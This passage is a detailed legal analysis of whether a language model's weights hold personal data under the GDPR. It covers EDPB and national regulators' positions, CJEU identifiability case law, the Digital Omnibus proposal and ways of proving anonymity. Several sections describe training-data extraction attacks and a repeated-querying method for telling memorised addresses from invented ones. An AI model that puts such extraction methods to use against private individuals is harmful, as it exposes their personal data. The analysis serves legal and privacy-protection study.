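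### Whether relations between tokens can be about a person

Even if no single token relates to Anna, a model may still contain her personal data. No single letter in a paper address book relates to her either, but the order of the letters records her address. The EDPB accepts that information can relate to a person even when it is encoded in a way that hides the connection, such as a format only machines can read. Software may then be able to recognise and extract the information. The EDPB considers this particularly true of AI models, whose parameters represent statistical relationships in the training data. It adds that personal data extracted from a model may be accurate or inaccurate.

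The Commissioner can answer that an address book fixes the order of its letters, while a model only makes some orders more probable than others. But the "Mü" and "ller" example leaves out most of what a language model does. The model does not predict a token from its immediate neighbour alone. It calculates

*P*(next token | all the preceding tokens in the context).

Suppose a model gives Anna's house number a probability of 90% after a sentence containing her full name and street, but only 0.2% on average after the same sentence with other people's names. Her name makes the number 450 times as likely, which is about 8.8 bits of information (log₂ 450). "Ller" follows "Mü" for every Müller in Germany, so that relation is information about the German language. The link to the house number disappears without Anna's name in the prompt, and is hard to describe as anything but information about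 her.

The Commissioner's focus on embeddings may have made it easy to overlook links such as one between a full name and an address. Token embeddings are only part of a large model's weights. Most of the other weights are in layers that combine information from the whole context, and such a link would depend on those layers.

Experiments can test whether a given model has learned such a link. The *Hubble* experiments used biographies of invented people, who existed only in the training text. When Wei and colleagues' models supplied one of these people's birthdays, the date could not have come from general knowledge of the language. A few such results refute the claim that training always removes the reference to an individual, but they do not show that the reference survived in Anna's case.

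One of the Commissioner's own examples also suggests that a model holds more than general patterns. The AI company Anthropic altered an internal feature of its model Claude that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and the chatbot then kept talking about the bridge whatever people asked. The Commissioner cites this to show that nobody can adjust particular parameters without risking the whole model. Yet the researchers could do it only because they had found something inside the model that corresponded to one particular bridge. We can infer little about Anna from this example, because a famous bridge appears in far more training text than a private person does.

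### Encryption, statistics and incomplete copies

Some critics compare a model to an encrypted file, which contains personal data even though nobody can read it without the key. The Hamburg Commissioner rejects the comparison because no key can restore a language model's complete training data. Encryption pairs every plaintext with exactly one ciphertext, so the right key restores the whole file.

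This is correct, since a model has room for only a tiny fraction of its training text. But the GDPR protects each piece of information about a person, whatever happens to the rest of the collection. If a fire destroyed 999 of a clinic's 1,000 patient files, the last one would still be personal data. For some texts, the right opening words work much like a key, as they did when Cooper and colleagues recovered almost all of a Harry Potter novel from Llama 3.1 70B. The Commissioner has shown that a model is not an encrypted copy of its training set, but has not ruled out that readable fragments survive in it.

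In guidelines from October 2023, which the Commissioner cites in support, Denmark's data protection authority took the view that an AI model as such contains no personal data and is merely the result of processing it. The authority compared a model to a statistical report, which is not personal data if it contains only aggregated data and conclusions.

The comparison suits some models well. A formula that predicts house prices from floor area and distance to the station might have three parameters, fitted to a million sales. Nobody could recover one seller's price from them. But statistics stop being anonymous when a figure depends on one person. The average salary of the women in a department is personal data if the department has only one woman and readers know who she is. A large language model has billions of parameters, enough to fit common patterns and some exceptions, so its weights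 can be anonymous with respect to most people in the training data but still contain personal data about a few.

Veale, Binns and Edwards raised this possibility well before ChatGPT in *Algorithms that remember* (2018), which the EDPB cites. They argued that turning training data into a model is not always a one-way process, and that some models could meet the legal definition of personal data because they are vulnerable to membership inference or model inversion. Membership inference estimates whether a record was in the training set, while model inversion reconstructs features of the training data from a model's behaviour. The Commissioner excludes both attacks from its discussion of extraction because they don't recover the record itself. That distinction is reasonable for a claim about storage, but it is less persuasive as an argument about whether the GDPR applies, since membership of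 a clinic's training set can itself be sensitive.

### What the Court of Justice requires

The Commissioner's reading of the case law is narrower than the decisions it relies on. In *Nowak* (2017), the CJEU held that exam answers relate to the candidate because of their content, purpose and effect: they reflect what the candidate knows, they serve to assess the candidate, and the result can affect the candidate's career. People do not use exam answers to look someone up, as they use a vehicle number to look up a car and its owner. Any one of the three links in *Nowak* is enough. The Commissioner cites the paragraph that sets out this test but then asks for a "direct, targeted association", a phrase that does not appear in the GDPR's definition of personal data. The EDPB instead emphasises the words "any information" in that definition, which it takes as a sign that the concept is meant to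 be wide.

A link through content is easy to argue if a model reliably completes Anna's name with her address. A link through purpose or effect is harder to argue, because the firm has no purpose concerning Anna and drafting emails to customers has no effect on her. The Commissioner was right that the CJEU had not ruled on language models when it wrote, and none of the earlier cases involved information that exists only as a tendency to produce certain words. A court could still decide that a tendency is too indirect, but it would have to explain why the model file does not contain an address that anyone can get from it on request.

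### How much effort is disproportionate

On the effort of extraction, the Hamburg Commissioner and the EDPB both start from the CJEU's 2016 judgment in *Breyer*. The court held that a means of identification is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it or if it would take a disproportionate effort in time, cost and labour, so that the risk appears insignificant. The Commissioner relies on the part about effort and prohibition, while the EDPB takes the word "insignificant". This disagreement is mostly about facts, unlike the one over tokens.

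The Commissioner anticipates the objection that Nasr and colleagues spent only about $200 on their attack on ChatGPT, and replies that this figure covers the queries but not the researchers' expertise, their time or the comparison with nine terabytes of web text. It also points out that developers improve their safeguards after attacks are published, so the next attacker has to find a new method.

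These points hold for a bulk attack on a hosted model, but they apply less well to an attacker who wants one person's address from a downloaded model. A few thousand prompts might be enough to extract Anna's address, and a published script can replace most of the expertise needed. The attacker needs no training data if the correct address comes up more often than any wrong one. Improved safeguards on a developer's servers do not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

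The suggestion that extraction may be illegal has a similar limit. The Commissioner cites section 202a of the German Criminal Code, which punishes people who gain access to protected data by overcoming its protection. That might cover someone who defeats a hosted chatbot's safeguards, but it is difficult to see what protection a person overcomes by prompting an open-weight model that the developer lets anyone download.

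Two of the Commissioner's factual assumptions no longer hold up. The Commissioner describes the reproduction of training data as something observed in fine-tuned models, but Carlini and colleagues had already extracted names and phone numbers from GPT-2 without fine-tuning it. Researchers have also addressed the possibility that a match is coincidental by running the same test on text the model cannot have seen. It is still plausible that most individuals' data would be hard to extract. An attacker might spend a great deal of effort and find nothing about a private person whose details appeared on a handful of pages. An authority could accept that about a particular model and a particular person without accepting that language models never contain personal data.

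### The EDPB's answer

The Irish authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data, and the Board said no. Its opinion covers only models trained on such data, and it separates those meant to give out personal data from the rest.

A model designed to provide personal data about people in its training set, or to make that data available in some way, can never be anonymous. The Board's examples include a model that imitates a person's voice and any model designed to reply with personal data from the training when someone asks about a specific person. Developers of general-purpose assistants expect users to ask about politicians and athletes, and they want the answers to be correct. The Board does not specify whether that is enough to make a model "designed" to provide personal data. If it is, few popular assistants could ever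 be anonymous, but if the Board meant only products such as a searchable staff directory built into a model, the second example covers very little of the market.

Any other model is anonymous only if, given the methods that the controller or anyone else could reasonably be expected to use, two things are insignificantly likely:

- that someone extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods;
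- that someone obtains such data from queries, intentionally or not.

Direct extraction includes deducing the data from the model itself with little or no use of its query interface. A tester who has the weights and calculates the probability of each token in Anna's address comes close to this. An output filter may make a query less likely to reveal the address, but it does not hinder someone who has the weights. A model could therefore pass the test for queries and still fail the one for direct extraction. The words "intentionally or not" mean that accidents count too, such as when an employee asks for a sample letter and gets one with Anna's real address at the top.

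The Board requires both likelihoods to be insignificant "for any data subject". It attaches no number to "insignificant", and the choice of what to measure matters a great deal. Suppose that a training set contains details of 10 million people and that each of them has a one-in-a-million chance of losing those details to an attacker. If the chances are independent, the attacker can expect to obtain data about ten people, and the probability of obtaining data about at least one is

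1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000,000 ≈ 99.995%.

The risk to each person looks insignificant, but the model will almost certainly reveal someone's data. The Board's wording seems to require a person-by-person test, which this model might pass. The same wording rules out relying on averages, so the model fails if it readily reveals one person's address, even if the other 9,999,999 people face no risk.

Applied strictly, this test would class very few general-purpose language models as anonymous. Even widely known facts about public figures are personal data, and in Staufer's tests even a small model had memorised many of them. A user who asks a model where a head of government was born will usually get the right answer without having to attack the model. The Board leaves such cases to the national authorities, which may be reluctant to treat every capable model as a file of personal data just because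 it can reproduce such facts.

Even then, the firm would not automatically have duties to Anna. The test classifies the model as a whole, whereas a person's rights of access and erasure cover only data about that person. A model can fail the test because it reproduces a politician's details, yet contain nothing about Anna. The firm would hold personal data and need a legal basis for doing so, but Anna would have nothing in the weights to erase.

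The Board also counts inaccurate data, which weakens the Commissioner's point that attackers can't verify what they find, because a false statement about Anna still relates to her. But language models often invent a plausible address when someone asks for one, and if every invented detail about a person in the training set counted, no language model could pass. A more workable reading would cover false details only if they derive from that person's training data. It would include GPT-2's mixed-up account of a real murder but exclude a house number that the model would have made up for any name.

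The Board expects most models to need a thorough evaluation before an authority accepts that they are anonymous. The outcome may differ between a public model and one that only employees can use. The law firm VISCHER had already argued in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024) that the answer depends on who writes the prompts and who sees the outputs.

### Positions in Germany, Denmark, California and the UK

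Germany has a data protection authority in each state as well as a federal commissioner, the BfDI, and not all of them have followed Hamburg. Three months after Hamburg's discussion paper, Baden-Württemberg's authority updated its own, and A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI* summarises the update. The federal commissioner opened a public consultation, announced in a press release, BfDI (2025). In California, the legislature settled what forms personal information can take in AB 1008, a 2024 amendment to the state's consumer privacy law.

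| Body | Date | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Danish authority | October 2023 | An AI model as such contains no personal data |
| Hamburg Commissioner | July 2024 | A language model stores no personal data |
| California legislature | September 2024 | Personal information can exist in AI systems that are capable of outputting it |
| Baden-Württemberg authority | October 2024 | Numbers that encode data can identify a person, so the provider of an AI system must assess what third parties could receive as output |
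| EDPB | December 2024 | A model trained on personal data may or may not be anonymous, and authorities must assess each one |
| BfDI | July 2025 | Language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim |

The Danish and Hamburg positions both predate the EDPB's opinion, which the two authorities must now take into account. An authority could still find that a particular language model is anonymous, but it would need evidence about that model, not just a general argument from tokens or statistics. The BfDI used the EDPB's opinion as the background for its consultation, *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* (2025), and asked experts to help it develop practical approaches. It evidently thought the opinion had not settled how to handle memorised data.

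California's wording avoids much of the European argument. The statute lists AI systems, alongside compressed and encrypted files, as "abstract digital formats" in which personal information can exist. A model can therefore resemble either an encrypted file or a statistical report, as long as it can output the information. However, the statute refers to AI systems, and a system can also output details it has just found on the web. The amendment does not make every model personal information, and Californian law has exclusions, notably for much publicly available information. Anna's address, which is on 40 public web pages, might therefore be excluded. The GDPR has no such general exclusion.

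The UK's position is the hardest to establish. In its earlier consultation, the ICO considered what would follow if the weights contained personal data. On 8 October 2026 it published *Building trust and transparency into generative AI development*, a report on its supervision of large AI developers. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, mentions that the report includes the ICO's position on whether foundation models (large general-purpose models) can themselves contain personal data, but does not describe that position. Jameson, in *Mind the gap*, lists "models and personal data" among the five topics the regulator covered. He finds that British and European guidance for generative AI developers broadly aligns but differs in practical detail. Broad alignment would be surprising if the ICO had adopted Hamburg's categorical view, but his finding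 concerns the guidance as a whole.

The ICO's other statements suggest that it takes memorisation seriously. According to Poireault (2026), in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*, it has noted a growing number of reports showing that it is feasible to extract training data, which may include email signatures and passwords. The regulator also concedes that current training practices present "technical challenges" for compliance with UK law and is raising the matter with the government (Privacy Laws & Business, *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*). This concession is weaker evidence about the weights, because scraping and training raise legal problems whether or not the weights retain personal data.

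The ICO has also rejected many developers' argument that they never intended to process personal data and did so only incidentally. Its *Tackling misconceptions* states that data protection law applies to incidental and unintentional processing too. So if Anna's address is in the weights, the fact that nobody intended it to be there doesn't change its legal status.

The ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models* reports a different argument from technology trade bodies. Relying on Article 11 of the GDPR, they contended that data in a model is not personal if the developer cannot identify whom it relates to. Article 11 is a poor basis for this claim because it presupposes that the data is personal. It relieves controllers of certain duties when they process personal data for purposes that don't require identifying anyone. A developer's ignorance also cannot be decisive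 on its own. The developer may never have heard of Anna, but a model that prints her address next to her full name identifies her to whoever reads the output.

### Copyright rulings on the same factual question

In November 2025, two courts in copyright cases reached different results on whether weights can contain a copy of a work. The Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German society that manages music rights. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The court considered the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence and concluded that the models had memorised them. It held that memorising the lyrics counted as reproduction under copyright law, even though the models stored them only as probability values.

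Getty Images, a picture agency, argued in the High Court in London that Stability AI's image model, Stable Diffusion, was an "infringing copy" under the UK's copyright statute. The judge accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible, but held that a model which does not store or reproduce any copyright works, and never has, is not one. Both judgments were at first instance and open to appeal, and the High Court gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

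The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich court had evidence of outputs that matched the songs, while the London judge proceeded on the basis that Stable Diffusion's weights held no copies of Getty's pictures. Neither court had to decide whether all models store their training data.

The Munich ruling weakens Hamburg's argument. The court found song lyrics in a language model that also works with tokens and probabilities. If weights can contain lyrics in that form, the form alone doesn't prevent them from containing an address.

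But the test for personal data is looser than the copyright test in some respects and stricter in others. Copyright protects original expression, so a court looks for a recognisable part of a work. The GDPR has no minimum length or originality requirement, so it can cover Anna's address, a plain fact of perhaps ten tokens that copyright would not protect. It also covers false statements about her, whereas a garbled lyric may no longer resemble the song closely enough to infringe. However, the weights contain personal data only if someone could identify Anna by means reasonably likely to be used. Copyright has no such requirement, so neither court had reason to consider it.

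## Whether the answer can differ between developer and deployer

The weights contain Anna's personal data only if somebody could identify her, and lawyers disagree about who must be able to do so. On a broad reading of the GDPR, information is personal data for everyone who holds it if anyone could identify the person. On a holder-specific reading, it is personal data for an organisation only if that organisation could identify the person with the means available to it. If the holder-specific reading is correct, identical copies of a 16-gigabyte file could be personal data on the developer's server but not on the firm's.

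Recital 26 covers the means available to the controller "or another person" but doesn't specify which other persons matter, so it doesn't settle whether the answer can differ between developer and deployer. The CJEU has addressed this question in four main judgments, none of them about an AI model. The three most recent date from after Brexit, so UK courts may consider them but need not follow them.

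### Four judgments on identifiability

In *Breyer* (2016), a German politician objected to federal websites logging every visitor's internet address. His internet provider assigned a new address for each connection, so only the provider knew which customer had used it. The CJEU held that the address could still be personal data for the government if the government had a legal way to obtain the provider's records. German law seemed to offer one through the authorities after a cyberattack. The court therefore considered what the website operator itself could do, including with help it could lawfully get from others.

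*Scania* (2023) concerned a truck manufacturer's duty to share repair information with independent traders. An association of parts dealers also wanted the vehicle identification numbers, which appear on registration certificates with the owner's name and address. The CJEU held that the number is personal data for a trader who can reasonably connect it to an individual owner, and that it is then indirectly personal data for the manufacturer that supplies it. A company can therefore have data protection duties for information that it cannot link to anyone, if it passes the information to somebody who can.

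*OC v Commission* (2024) arose from a press release in which the EU's anti-fraud office accused a Greek researcher of misusing a grant. The office did not name her, but it mentioned her gender, her nationality, her father's occupation and the size of the grant, and a journalist worked out who she was. The General Court, the EU's lower court, thought readers could not reasonably identify her from the press release. The CJEU disagreed because readers could combine the details with other information, and people in her field who knew her career were particularly likely to recognise her.

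*EDPS v SRB* (2025) is the most important of the four for deployers. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had arranged the takeover of Banco Popular Español and invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, after replacing each author's name with a code that only the SRB could match to the name. Several authors complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte would receive their comments, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed with them. The General Court annulled his decision in 2023 because he had not examined whether Deloitte could identify the authors.

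The CJEU set that ruling aside on 4 September 2025, but accepted part of its reasoning. Data is pseudonymised when nobody can attribute it to a person without additional information, such as a key, which the controller keeps separately. The court held that such data is not automatically personal data "in all cases and for every person" (quoted in the law firm Kennedys' *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers*). Its status for a recipient depends on whether the recipient can identify the people concerned by means reasonably likely to be used. The SRB still could not rely on Deloitte not knowing who those people were, because the court assessed the duty to inform them from the controller's viewpoint at the time of collection, and the SRB knew their identities (Clifford Chance, *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB*, 2025).

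The title of Chiara's (2025) case note, *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, describes the part of the judgment that helps recipients, but the judgment does not help whoever collected the data. If weights are personal data for a developer, its duties to the people in the training set continue even if no deployer can identify any of those people.

### The training set as a key

Lewis Silkin's *It's nothing personal* applies the SRB judgment to the data that developers train on. Applying the judgment to weights is a further step. The deployer would compare itself to Deloitte and the developer to the SRB, with the training set as the key. If the model outputs an address for Anna, the developer can search the training set to check whether the address came from it. The deployer has no training set to search, and the address might be invented. On this argument, the developer can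 obtain information about Anna from the weights, but the deployer can obtain only a plausible guess.

Suppose someone asks a model for the addresses of 1,000 people. The model has memorised ten of them and invents the rest. The developer can pick out the ten, but the deployer sees 1,000 addresses that look equally real, each with a 1% chance of being memorised.

But the firm can often tell memorised addresses from invented ones by repeating its questions. Suppose the model gives a memorised address in 60% of its answers and never gives any particular invented address in more than 5%. The firm can ask each question 20 times and keep any address that comes up at least eight times. On average, this catches 9.8 of the ten memorised addresses and lets through fewer than 0.1 invented ones. Real models may repeat an invented address more often than this, but a web search would remove most of the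 doubt about Anna's address. The developer's advantage is large mainly when the training text came from a source that outsiders cannot consult, such as a clinic's files.

The comparison with Deloitte has a deeper flaw, because the SRB's key showed who had written a comment, while the training set shows whether an output is genuine. An address printed under Anna's full name points to Anna even if the reader cannot verify it. The training set can help prove that the weights contain her address, but the firm has the address even without that proof.

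### What the deployer and its customers could find out

A firm that has downloaded a model can query it for personal data as easily as anyone else, and more easily than the users of a hosted chatbot, because no provider limits the number of prompts or filters the answers. The firm's best argument against having data protection duties is that it is not reasonably likely to make such queries, since it uses the model to draft emails and has no reason to look for strangers' addresses.

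*Breyer* makes relying on this reply risky. The German government did not need to plan to identify ordinary visitors to its websites. A legal route that it might use after an attack could be enough to make those visitors identifiable. The EDPB also tells authorities to judge the available means by objective factors, such as cost, time, available technology and the additional information within a person's reach. A firm's lack of interest in Anna bears on how likely it is to search for her, but it would be weak evidence that the firm cannot identify her.

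A further difficulty is that the information in the four cases did not name anyone, so someone had to bring in a second source: an internet provider's records, a registration certificate, knowledge of a researcher's career or the SRB's key. A model that completes Anna's rare name with her address does not need one. A defender of the firm could point out that whoever typed her name had already identified her and that the model only added a fact, but a customer database also adds facts about people whom its users look up by name.

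What the firm's customers can recognise also matters. If its model drafts a reply that describes a stranger without naming her, and the customer recognises a neighbour, the description would be personal data under *Scania* for the customer and indirectly for the firm that supplied it. *OC v Commission* supports this, since the anti-fraud office had to account for readers who knew more than was in its press release. A deployer that shows outputs to the public must therefore consider whom the public could recognise, as well as whom its own staff could. It is less clear that one recognisable output makes the whole weight file personal data for the firm, because the firm gave the customer only the reply and not the weights, whereas the manufacturer in *Scania* supplied the vehicle identification numbers themselves.

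The holder-specific argument is much stronger for models trained on coded records. Suppose a hospital group replaces patients' names with numbers, trains a model on the records and keeps the key. If the model can output that patient 48213 has diabetes, the group can look up the patient, but an outside company that runs the model normally cannot. This is close to the position of the SRB and Deloitte, and the weights could well be personal data for the group alone. The outside company would still have to check that the records contain no combination of details that identifies someone, as the details in the press release did.

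A deployer may also be able to identify people whom the developer cannot. For example, a developer might train a model on accident reports containing number plates it cannot trace, and an insurer that deploys the model might recognise its customers' plates in the outputs. The information would then be personal data for the insurer and, if a court extended *Scania* to weights, indirectly for the developer.

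### Public, internal and hosted models

In paragraph 46 of its opinion, the EDPB distinguishes between public and internal models. An unknown number of people can attack a public model by unknown methods, so authorities may require different levels of testing and resistance to attacks. The distinction depends on who can access the model, and the Board still counts the means of people other than the controller, so this is not quite the holder-specific reading.

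If the firm puts its downloaded copy on a public server, the two readings lead to nearly the same result. The firm is then making the file available to anyone, and they can run any extraction method on it. By analogy with *Scania*, the weights would be personal data for the firm if some of the people who download them can reasonably extract Anna's address, even if the firm could not.

A firm has a better argument if only its employees use its copy of the model. It can limit who may send prompts, keep logs and forbid staff to look for information about strangers. The EDPB counts access limits and legal safeguards as part of the context. A staff rule is weaker than a statute, however, and *Breyer* refers to identification that the law prohibits. Authorities should also consider unintended access and disclosure, so the firm has to plan for stolen laptops as well as misuse by employees.

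The EDPB's example does not fully fit an employee-only copy of an open-weight model, because the Board was describing an internal model and this one is public even if the firm's copy is not. A stranger who wants Anna's address can download the same weights elsewhere, so locking the firm's server does little to protect it. On the broad reading, the stranger's ability to extract the address weighs against treating any copy as anonymous. On the holder-specific reading, it weighs only against the copies that the stranger can reach, so the firm's copy might be anonymous while an identical one on a public platform is not. The EDPB has not said which reading applies to a private copy of a public model.

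The customer of a hosted model does not hold the weights, so whether they are personal data is primarily the provider's concern, unless the customer shares responsibility for the provider's storage of them. But the customer receives the model's outputs as readable text, and an output that contains Anna's name and address is not anonymous under any theory of identifiability.

### The Commission's proposed definition

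The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would have kept the existing definition in Article 4(1) and added a holder-specific test in three sentences:

- Information about a person is "not necessarily personal data for every other person or entity" merely because another entity can identify that person.
- Information is not personal for a given entity if that entity cannot identify the person, taking into account the means it is reasonably likely to use.
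- Such information does not become personal for that entity merely because a potential later recipient has the means to identify the person.

The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) reproduces the Commission's explanatory recital, which states that passing information on "renders that information personal data only for those third parties" who can identify the person.

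The Commission presented the change as a clarification based on the CJEU's case law. The sentence about a given entity is close to what the court held about Deloitte, although the court was discussing pseudonymised data and the Commission's text covers all information. The sentence about later recipients is harder to reconcile with *Scania*, where the number was indirectly personal data for the manufacturer because of what the recipients could do with it.

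The EDPB and the EDPS objected in a joint opinion in February 2026. They wanted a definition to state "what personal data is, instead of what it is not", and expected the negative wording to increase legal uncertainty, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. They also opposed the Commission's plan to decide by implementing act when pseudonymised data stops being personal. The EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the changes "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", White reports.

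D9+ business federations (2026), representing employers in eleven member states, defended the proposal and wrote that dropping the new definition risked undermining some of the package's most important simplification goals. A supporter of reform might still expect little from new wording. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that, unless the institutions change, the authorities that have read the GDPR broadly would read its new exemptions narrowly.

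### What happened in the Council and Parliament

The member states' first draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), removed the new definition in February and instead asked the EDPB to explain when pseudonymised data is no longer personal for certain entities. France welcomed the change in comments that appear in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), because it kept the current definition as the CJEU has interpreted it in its most recent case law. Deleting the Commission's three sentences did not restore the broad reading, because the SRB judgment still applies without them.

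The campaign group EDRi also welcomed the deletion, but its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) warned that a new recital still invited a broad holder-specific interpretation. Later drafts moved further towards that interpretation for pseudonymised data. By June, the Council had a separate Article 29a on pseudonymisation, with a paragraph about passing such data to someone who can identify the people concerned. The accompanying recital followed *Scania* in stating that the data could become personal for both the sender and the recipient. A draft of 3 September provided that pseudonymised data is not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual, according to Tar's *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (2026).

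Accounts differ on the position that the governments agreed on 21 October. White reports that it keeps the existing definition, while Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, describes a relative definition with a new article on pseudonymisation. Both could be right if the agreed text follows the September draft, which left the general definition unchanged and set out elsewhere a rule for pseudonymised data that depends on who holds the data.

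The European Parliament had not adopted a position by 25 October, and negotiations with the Council cannot begin until it does. Rijo reports that members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and the Council's text gave no date for a vote. In March the EU's heads of government had called for agreement on the package before the end of 2026. The Commission's definition could still return through Parliament. Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law who welcomes its withdrawal, warned in an October paper that attempts to revive it continue. Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026) summarises his findings. The existing definition remains in force for now.

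### What each version would mean for deployers

Under the existing definition, the firm has to consider its own means of identifying people and the means of anyone it gives the file or its outputs to. If a few thousand prompts would reliably extract Anna's name and address from its copy, the firm would struggle to show that the weights are anonymous. A company that runs the hospital group's model without the key has a much better case for anonymity.

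The Commission's version would help ordinary deployers considerably. The firm could disregard what its customers or later recipients might recognise and argue only about its own likely behaviour, namely that it drafts emails and has no plans to extract anything. An authority could cite *Breyer* and reply that the firm has the model and a place to type prompts, so it can identify Anna whenever it chooses. The outcome would depend on whether "cannot identify" covers an organisation that could identify someone but has no reason to try. Another of the Commission's recitals acknowledges that personal data may in some instances remain in an AI model, so the Commission did not assume that weights always fall outside the GDPR.

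If the authorities accepted the firm's argument, Anna would have to turn to the developer, which would find it difficult to claim that it cannot identify her because it has the training set. This might not help her much if the developer has closed down or European authorities cannot reach it in practice, because the downloaded copies would still work.

The Council's version would change much less for the firm. A rule for pseudonymised data could cover a model trained on coded patient records, but nobody replaced Anna's name with a code before training. Deployers might benefit more from the Council's new Article 88bis, on AI and legitimate interests. The campaign group noyb objects in *AI* (2026) that this article would make it generally lawful to process personal data in the context of AI. That would make it easier for the firm to justify having Anna's address, but would not make the address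 anonymous.

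## How anonymity could be shown

If the firm could show that its model is anonymous, it would need no legal basis for keeping the file. The EDPB considers a mere assertion of anonymity insufficient and tells authorities to look for evidence. Much of that evidence dates from the model's training, in which the firm had no part.

### Who has to prove what

The developer has the clearest duty. The accountability rule applies to it because it processed personal data when it collected and trained on the scraped pages, whatever the finished model contains. The Board says controllers must document such processing even if its aim is to anonymise. If an authority examines the documents and still can't confirm that the developer took effective measures, it may find a breach of the accountability rule. On this reasoning, the authority wouldn't first have to extract anyone's address from the model.

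The firm's position is less clear, because the accountability rule applies only to controllers and the firm may not be a controller of data in the weights. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't require the firm to keep proof of its anonymity. But if an authority asks for evidence and the firm has none, the firm can only repeat what the developer told it.

Failing to prove anonymity also does not prove that a model contains personal data. The EDPB's draft anonymisation guidelines offer controllers a simplified test that ignores differences in organisations' capabilities. Data that passes is safely anonymous, but the Board does not allow third parties to treat a failure as definitive proof that the data is personal. A developer might therefore be unable to show that its model is anonymous while nobody can show that it contains Anna's address. The developer could then be in breach because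 of poor documentation, but Anna would still struggle to enforce a right against the firm.

### The evidence authorities look for

The EDPB's opinion lists evidence that authorities may consider, and no single item is conclusive. The first item is whether the developer chose sources that suited the purpose and excluded inappropriate ones. A developer that left out people-search directories might have avoided some of the 40 pages about Anna.

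Authorities then ask whether the developer considered using anonymous or pseudonymised data, why it decided against this if it did, and what it filtered out before training. A filter that deletes home addresses is good evidence because a model can't memorise text that wasn't in its training data. But a filter that catches 95% of addresses would miss Anna's on two of the 40 pages on average, and if its misses are independent, it has a 13% chance of catching all 40. An authority would therefore need to know the filter's measured error rate as well as that the developer used one.

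The training method matters too. The Board mentions regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training examples too closely. It gives more weight to differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much any one example can affect the trained model. It also considers output filters, though these may reduce only the risk from queries.

Audits and code reviews can show whether the developer did what it had planned. For attack tests, the Board wants to know who ran them, when, how and to what extent. Withstanding a known attack is evidence of resistance to that attack only. The developer's file should also include its assumptions about possible attackers, the measures it took for each source, and the ratio of training data to parameters. Authorities should ideally check what the developer told deployers about its safeguards and the remaining risks.

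The EDPB's 2026 draft guidelines set out three criteria for anonymity. The consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Data meets "No Record Isolation" if no combination of details in it is unique to one person, and "No Linkage" concerns matching its records with records held elsewhere. Both suit tables better than language models, which usually have no separate records. "No Inference" matters most here. A model fails it if someone can enter what they already know about a person and obtain new information that comes from that person's data, not from general knowledge, and could affect that person's rights or interests. A model that fails needs further analysis but is not automatically personal data.

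The guidelines explain how to separate a person's own data from general knowledge. If nobody can trace how an output arose, a tester can compare two versions of the model, one trained on all the data and one trained without that person's data. If only the first produces Anna's address, the address came from the pages about her. If both produce it, perhaps because nearly everybody in her village lives on the same street, the address is only a good guess. This test defines the difference clearly, but it is expensive to run. Few developers would train an 8-billion-parameter model a second time to check one address, so they have to rely on smaller models or on comparisons with people who were not in the training data.

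One success is enough for an attack to count, but the attacker must be reasonably confident in the result. In one of the Board's examples, an attacker uses a dataset to infer the salaries of a large organisation's employees. The method works for only one employee, and the attacker can't tell which one, so the inference does not violate the criterion. A developer could make the same argument about a model that mixes real addresses with invented ones, unless repeated questions would reveal which addresses are real.

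The Board also cautions against relying on an organisation's "lack of motivation", because motives change and identification can happen by accident. This weakens the firm's argument that it only drafts emails. A ban in a contract does not count as a legal prohibition, although it can supplement technical measures.

### The CNIL's method and PANAME

*Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), from France's supervisory authority, the CNIL, turns the EDPB's opinion into a procedure for developers. It starts with warning signs, such as names or exact addresses in the training set, rare or duplicated records, a large number of parameters relative to the data, and published attacks on similar models. When such signs are present, the developer usually has to run attack tests, though their absence does not prove that a model is anonymous. In one example, the CNIL concludes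 that the developer of a large language model trained on unmodified text from the internet must test the model.

The developer should start with easy attacks and move on to harder ones. When an attack succeeds, the developer identifies what kind of personal data it extracted. The developer can then stop and assume that every kind of data in the training set is equally easy to extract, or keep testing to get a more precise answer.

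The CNIL illustrates this with a hospital that trains a model on public text and then fine-tunes it on pseudonymised medical reports. Simple queries extract personal data from the public text but nothing from the reports. If the hospital does no further testing, it must treat the medical data as highly exposed too. If harder attacks also fail to extract medical data, it can justify lighter safeguards than a model that leaks patients' details would need.

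A developer can also place a model that is not anonymous inside a system that limits access to it and alters its outputs. The CNIL accepts that using such a system may fall outside the GDPR if users cannot reach the model itself and attack tests show that the likelihood of extraction is insignificant. It recommends that a provider who makes this claim give users enough documentation to verify it. For a model claimed to be anonymous in itself, the CNIL calls sharing the analysis only "good practice". A deployer that downloads such a model therefore has less support from the CNIL when asking for evidence, even though it holds the whole file.

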